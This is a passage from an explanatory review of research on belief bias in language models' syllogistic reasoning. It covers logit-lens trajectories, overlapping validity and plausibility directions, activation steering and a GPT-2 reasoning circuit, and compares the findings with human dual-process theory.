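Here $A$ is accuracy, V and I stand for valid and invalid, and B and U stand for believable and unbelievable. A general tendency to answer "invalid" lowers $A_{VB}$ and $A_{VU}$ together, so it largely cancels out. The paper calls the result the content effect. The table shows direct-answer accuracies for five of its ten models.

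| Model | Valid, believable (%) | Valid, unbelievable (%) | Invalid, believable (%) | Invalid, unbelievable (%) | Content effect (points) | Content effect after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
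| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

All ten models showed a positive effect when they answered directly, so the bias is real. Gemma 3 27B, which seemed to have a reversed bias in the other study, showed an ordinary bias here.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures, multiplying each model's accuracy by one minus its belief gap. On English syllogisms, six models scored between 30.2 (Mistral 7B) and 79.4 (Gemma 3 12B) out of 100. Because the score combines accuracy with the belief gap, a 51 could mean 80% accuracy with a gap of 36 points or 51% accuracy with no gap.

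No published test of belief bias on syllogisms appears to cover the leading models of 2026. *DERELAB* (2026) studied a related tendency, confirmation bias, in which a model fails to revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

### The argument from false demonstrations

Halawi and colleagues' results suggest an explanation of belief bias:

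1. In the middle layers, the prior-consistent answer leads.
2. Later layers bring in what the prompt states.
3. This order carries over from labels and facts to logical inference.
4. Belief bias is therefore a late update that falls short, because the premises arrive after belief has already favored an answer and do not fully reverse it.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that memorized answers lead in early layers. GPT-J's middle layers favored correct labels for film reviews, but in GPT-2 small, the memorized answer "Apple" had no clear early lead over "Google", the answer given in the prompt. In most of the models Gao tested, memorized answers to open questions rarely ranked near the top before the last layers.

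Syllogisms make an early lead even less likely, because "invalid" is not a memorized answer to the argument that whales can walk. To reach "invalid" from the stored fact that whales cannot walk, the model has to detect that the conclusion contradicts this fact and then reject the argument because of the contradiction. No study shows that models complete these steps by the middle layers.

The claim about later layers also fits tasks with copied labels better than tasks that require logic. In GPT-J, late attention heads copy a label from the demonstrations. The whale argument contains no verdict to copy, because its validity depends on how the two premises combine. If an instruction mentions both "valid" and "invalid", copying gives neither a clear advantage. Ma and colleagues' work on retrieved documents describes the opposite order, in which late MLP blocks restore the memorized answer.

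If the same order holds in logic, it would have the opposite effect on accuracy. With false demonstrations, the model errs by following the prompt, so the late layers do harm and stopping early can help. In belief bias, the model errs by following what it learned in training, so the late layers would correct the error and stopping early would make the bias worse. The argument therefore predicts that on incongruent syllogisms, GPT-J will be less accurate when stopped after layer 16 than at its output.

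The order also doesn't determine which answer wins. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a question requires models to combine a counterfactual premise with their own knowledge, they repeatedly ignore the premise or rely on it too much. An explanation of belief bias has to account for why the late update is too weak for syllogisms but so strong for false labels.

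### Trajectories for a valid but unbelievable argument

Belief bias has at least two competing explanations. In one, the model computes from the premises that the argument is valid, and memorized knowledge then overrides this verdict in the late layers. In the other, the model represents validity and plausibility so similarly that an implausible conclusion directly lowers the support for "valid". The second explanation doesn't require either verdict to lead first, or the two to compete at all.

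The invented readings below show what each account predicts for the whale argument in a six-layer model. Each number is the logit of "valid" minus the logit of "invalid". The model wrongly answers "invalid" in all three rows.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late update that falls short | 0 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Late override by memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
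| Mixed representation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1 |

Stopping at an early layer would recover the correct answer only if memory overrides it in a late layer. A representation that mixes plausibility and validity would look like any other trajectory in which "valid" never leads. To help identify it, the same argument can be run with invented words in place of "mammals", "walk" and "whales". If plausibility and validity mix, the trajectories for the real and invented words should separate as soon as the model starts to form a verdict.

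### Lens readings on syllogisms

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the logit lens to syllogisms. They tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, on 192 syllogisms. Logic and belief conflicted in 48 of the syllogisms and agreed in another 48, and the remaining 96 used nonsense words.

To look for early support for a tempting wrong answer, they defined a "change of mind" score. Let $D^{l}$ be the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one at layer $l$, let $m$ be its lowest value at any layer, and let $L$ be the last layer. If $m$ is negative,

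$$CoM = \min(0, D^{L}) - m,$$

and otherwise the score is zero. It measures how far a model retreats from its strongest preference for the wrong answer. In the table above, the late update scores −1 − (−3) = 2. The other two trajectories score 0 because their lowest point is the final layer. If the late update had succeeded and ended at 2, it would score 3.

The late-update account therefore predicts a higher score on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict. Hu and colleagues did not find this, but they did find higher scores when models recalled capital cities, for instance when completing "The capital of Illinois is", where Chicago competes with Springfield. OLMo-2 13B favored the larger city in the middle layers and the actual capital in later ones. The score can therefore detect when a model favors a wrong answer in earlier layers, although here both cities come from memory.

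They also tested sentences in which the context contradicts a stereotype, such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a ___". These resemble the conflict prompts used for facts, with "man" as the prior-consistent answer and "woman" as the premise-consistent one. The change-of-mind score was not higher for these sentences either, which is further evidence against a general rule that the prior-consistent answer leads midway through the layers.

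Their other measure, the layer after which the correct answer stays ahead, was generally later on items with a tempting wrong answer. But the measure takes its maximum value when the model never settles on the correct answer, so more mistakes on these items would also raise it. All three invented trajectories would get the maximum.

A flaw in the lens could have hidden an early lead for belief. Suppose that at some middle layer it shifts every argument's score toward "valid" by 2. Many invalid arguments would then seem to start with the wrong answer ahead, whether or not their conclusions were believable, which would add noise to both groups. Hu and colleagues repeated part of their work with a tuned lens and got similar results, but they report this for how well layer measures predict human responses, not for the change-of-mind averages. Their comparison group is also mostly nonsense items.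 A better test would compare the 48 incongruent items with only the 48 congruent ones, and would treat valid and invalid arguments separately.

These results count against the late-update account but can't distinguish between its rivals. If memory overrides the correct verdict late, that verdict should be ahead in the middle layers and then fall behind, and the change-of-mind score would miss this pattern.

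### Validity and plausibility in nearly the same direction

The mixed account has the most direct evidence. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction at each layer of their ten models by taking the average activation for arguments the model called valid and subtracting the average for arguments it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements such as "Some dogs are cats" true or false. All activations came from the last token before the answer.

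To test whether these directions affect the answer, they added or subtracted each one to push the model away from its original verdict. This had almost no effect in the early layers but flipped nearly every answer in some late layers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then compared the directions at layers where the push flipped more than 75% of answers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.48 to 0.64. For two unrelated judgments, whether a request was harmful and whether one term was broader than another, the similarity to validity was between −0.17 and 0.13.

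A simplified calculation shows how such an overlap could cause belief bias. Suppose the premises contribute an amount $g$ along the validity direction, the conclusion's plausibility contributes an amount $b$ along the plausibility direction, and the angle between the two is $\theta$. The total along the validity direction is

$$s = g + b\cos\theta.$$

Suppose $\cos\theta = 0.6$ and a valid argument has $g = 0.5$. If the conclusion is implausible ($b = -1$), then $s = -0.1$ and the model answers "invalid". If the conclusion is plausible ($b = 1$), then $s = 1.1$. Both contributions could arrive at the same layer.

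In 2010, the psychologists Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief bias in people is a response bias, meaning that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to say "valid" without changing how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Similarly, plausibility shifts the total in the equation while $g$ stays the same.

An intervention by Bertolazzi and colleagues supports the overlap. They pushed validity judgments along the plausibility direction, and plausibility judgments along the validity direction. This flipped the answers in more than 75% of cases in at least one layer of every model except Qwen3-4B, where the rate reached about half.

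However, the two directions may overlap because "valid" and "true" both affirm something, while "invalid" and "false" both deny it. In late layers, just before the model gives its answer, both vectors could partly represent a choice between affirming and denying. The harmfulness control makes a general good-versus-bad direction less likely, but neither control requires the model to affirm or deny a claim. A better control would have the model answer "A" for valid and "B" for invalid, or judge whether the argument is *invalid*, so that a valid one requires a denial.

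The similarity predicts the size of the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But written reasoning reduced the content effect without reliably changing the similarity. This is consistent with the equation. If reasoning raised $g$ from 0.5 to 2, the whale argument would score 1.4 instead of −0.1, with the overlap unchanged. Plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations are also consistent with this explanation, since the points for valid and invalid arguments lay farther from the boundary between them after written reasoning.

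Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. Doing this at layer 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B cut the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model must have lost nearly as many correct answers on congruent items as it gained on incongruent ones. For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the paper also gives 96.70% as that model's accuracy with written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

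The models may mix the concepts because of their training text. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that valid arguments in ordinary writing usually have true premises, so the training text contains few valid arguments with false ones. This fits the test items, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. When a model rejects the whale argument, it may be reacting to the premise "All mammals can walk" rather than to the conclusion.

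### What the middle layers contain

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, trained probes for validity and plausibility on syllogisms from a set of about 16,000. In all the models they probed, both kinds of information were easiest to extract in the third quarter of the layers, so the results are no evidence that either belief or logic comes first. Two signals that peak together could still start at different layers, so comparing the layers where each probe first beats chance would be more informative.

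They also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to the activations while each model ran. The vector was the average difference between activations for correct verdicts and for wrong verdicts that followed plausibility. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering in the third quarter of the layers reduced their measure of the content effect from 30.8 to 14.0 and raised accuracy from 78.3% to 85.1%. It did not improve the results for Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B.

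Valentino and colleagues found that the vector's sign determined whether a model became more accurate on valid or on invalid arguments. In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, subtracting the vector gave the best results, whereas adding it should help if it pointed from biased reasoning toward sound reasoning. The vector thus seems to change how readily the model answers "valid" at least as much as it improves the model's logic.

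Maraia and colleagues used a more flexible method in the middle layers. They paired each ordinary syllogism with an abstract version, such as "All A are B", and trained small networks to predict the abstract version's activations from the ordinary one's. They then ran the model again and blended the predicted activations into its residual stream. They measured the effect with a score that combines accuracy with belief bias. The average score of their six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. It also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 across six other widely used languages, although the networks were trained only on English syllogisms.

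These gains show that middle-layer activations contain enough information to recover the right verdict and that a verdict inserted there controls the output. They don't show that the model reaches the verdict there by itself before belief overrides it, because the networks were trained using the correct answers. For each syllogism, the target was an abstract example with the same validity, and the networks also learned to avoid examples with the opposite validity. The syllogisms came from only 24 logical forms, and the researchers split them into training and test sets balanced by validity, not logical form. A network could therefore learn which forms are valid and feed that verdict into the model.

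### A circuit that completes syllogisms

An early study, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), traced the inference itself in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers. It used prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The valid completion is "C", and the easy mistake is "B", which would repeat the first sentence.

The order of steps within the model resembles a late correction. Attention heads in roughly layers 9 to 12 detect the repeated "A are" and copy "B" to the last token. At the position of "C", a head in layer 11 attends to the second "B" and adds a signal against "B" to the residual stream. From about layer 14, other heads move this signal and "C" itself to the last token, and the preference shifts from "B" to "C".

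However, the early answer comes from the prompt, so this is not evidence that the memorized answer leads first. The model has no memorized facts about the single letters A, B and C. An early preference can be wrong because a model repeats the text, even when belief is not involved.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. In one example, the premises are that all pilots are people and that all people are blond, so the valid way to complete "all pilots are" is "blond". The competing answer, "people", repeats the first premise and is also true. If "people" leads in the early layers, the lead could come from copying, from memory or from both.

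Ablation gives a clearer sign of interference from memory. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all attention heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit alone fully restored the model's performance on arguments about letters and largely restored it on arguments with true premises, but not on those with false premises. Removing the circuit hurt performance in every case. The model evidently uses the same heads for arguments with false premises but also needs others.

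They also changed only the subject, which should not affect whether "blond" or "people" follows. On average, the valid answer's lead stayed the same with letters but fell by 0.66 with words, where the effect varied widely (standard deviation 1.27). World knowledge therefore influences the inference, but the experiment does not show whether this happens before or after the valid answer forms.

### Fast answers in people and early layers in models

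The late-update account sounds plausible partly because it resembles dual-process theory, a well-known theory of human reasoning. In that theory, a fast intuitive process favors the believable answer, and slower deliberate reasoning sometimes corrects it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) cites a study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes whose title states a main piece of evidence for the theory, that rapid responding increases belief bias.

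Even in people, this finding doesn't prove that belief comes first, because someone in a hurry might start both processes at once but finish only the easier one. The finding does predict more belief bias when reasoning is cut short, and the equivalent prediction for a model is that stopping its computation early makes belief bias worse.

Hu and colleagues tested whether measures taken across all of a model's layers predict human accuracy and response times better than the model's final output does. In many cases they did, and on syllogisms the larger models tended to predict people better. This suggests that similar items are hard for both models and people. But the researchers compared summaries of whole trajectories and did not try to match particular layers with particular moments in a person's reasoning. Even when an item takes people longer, belief and logic may not influence the model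 in the same order as they influence people.

Layer depth differs from thinking time in several ways. A person can spend longer on a hard syllogism, while a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers. The premises are also available early, since layer 6 at the last token can use anything that layer 5 computed at "mammals" or "walk". And unlike a person's rushed answer, a lens reading from a middle layer is not an answer the model gives.

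Written reasoning is closer to thinking time because the model can return to the premises and use its own intermediate conclusions. It reduced the content effect in nine of Bertolazzi and colleagues' ten models. *DERELAB* similarly reports that extended thinking suppresses confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B. In the 14-model study, telling models to think step by step had no clear benefit, but the prompt also required a one-word answer.

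More text doesn't always help much. In Maraia and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5 7B's combined score from 50.8 to 81.7 but Mistral 7B's only from 30.2 to 34.3. The written steps can contain the same bias as a direct answer. The nearest equivalent of hurrying a person would be to interrupt this reasoning at different points and ask for a verdict, as Feng and colleagues did with questions that included a user's opinion.
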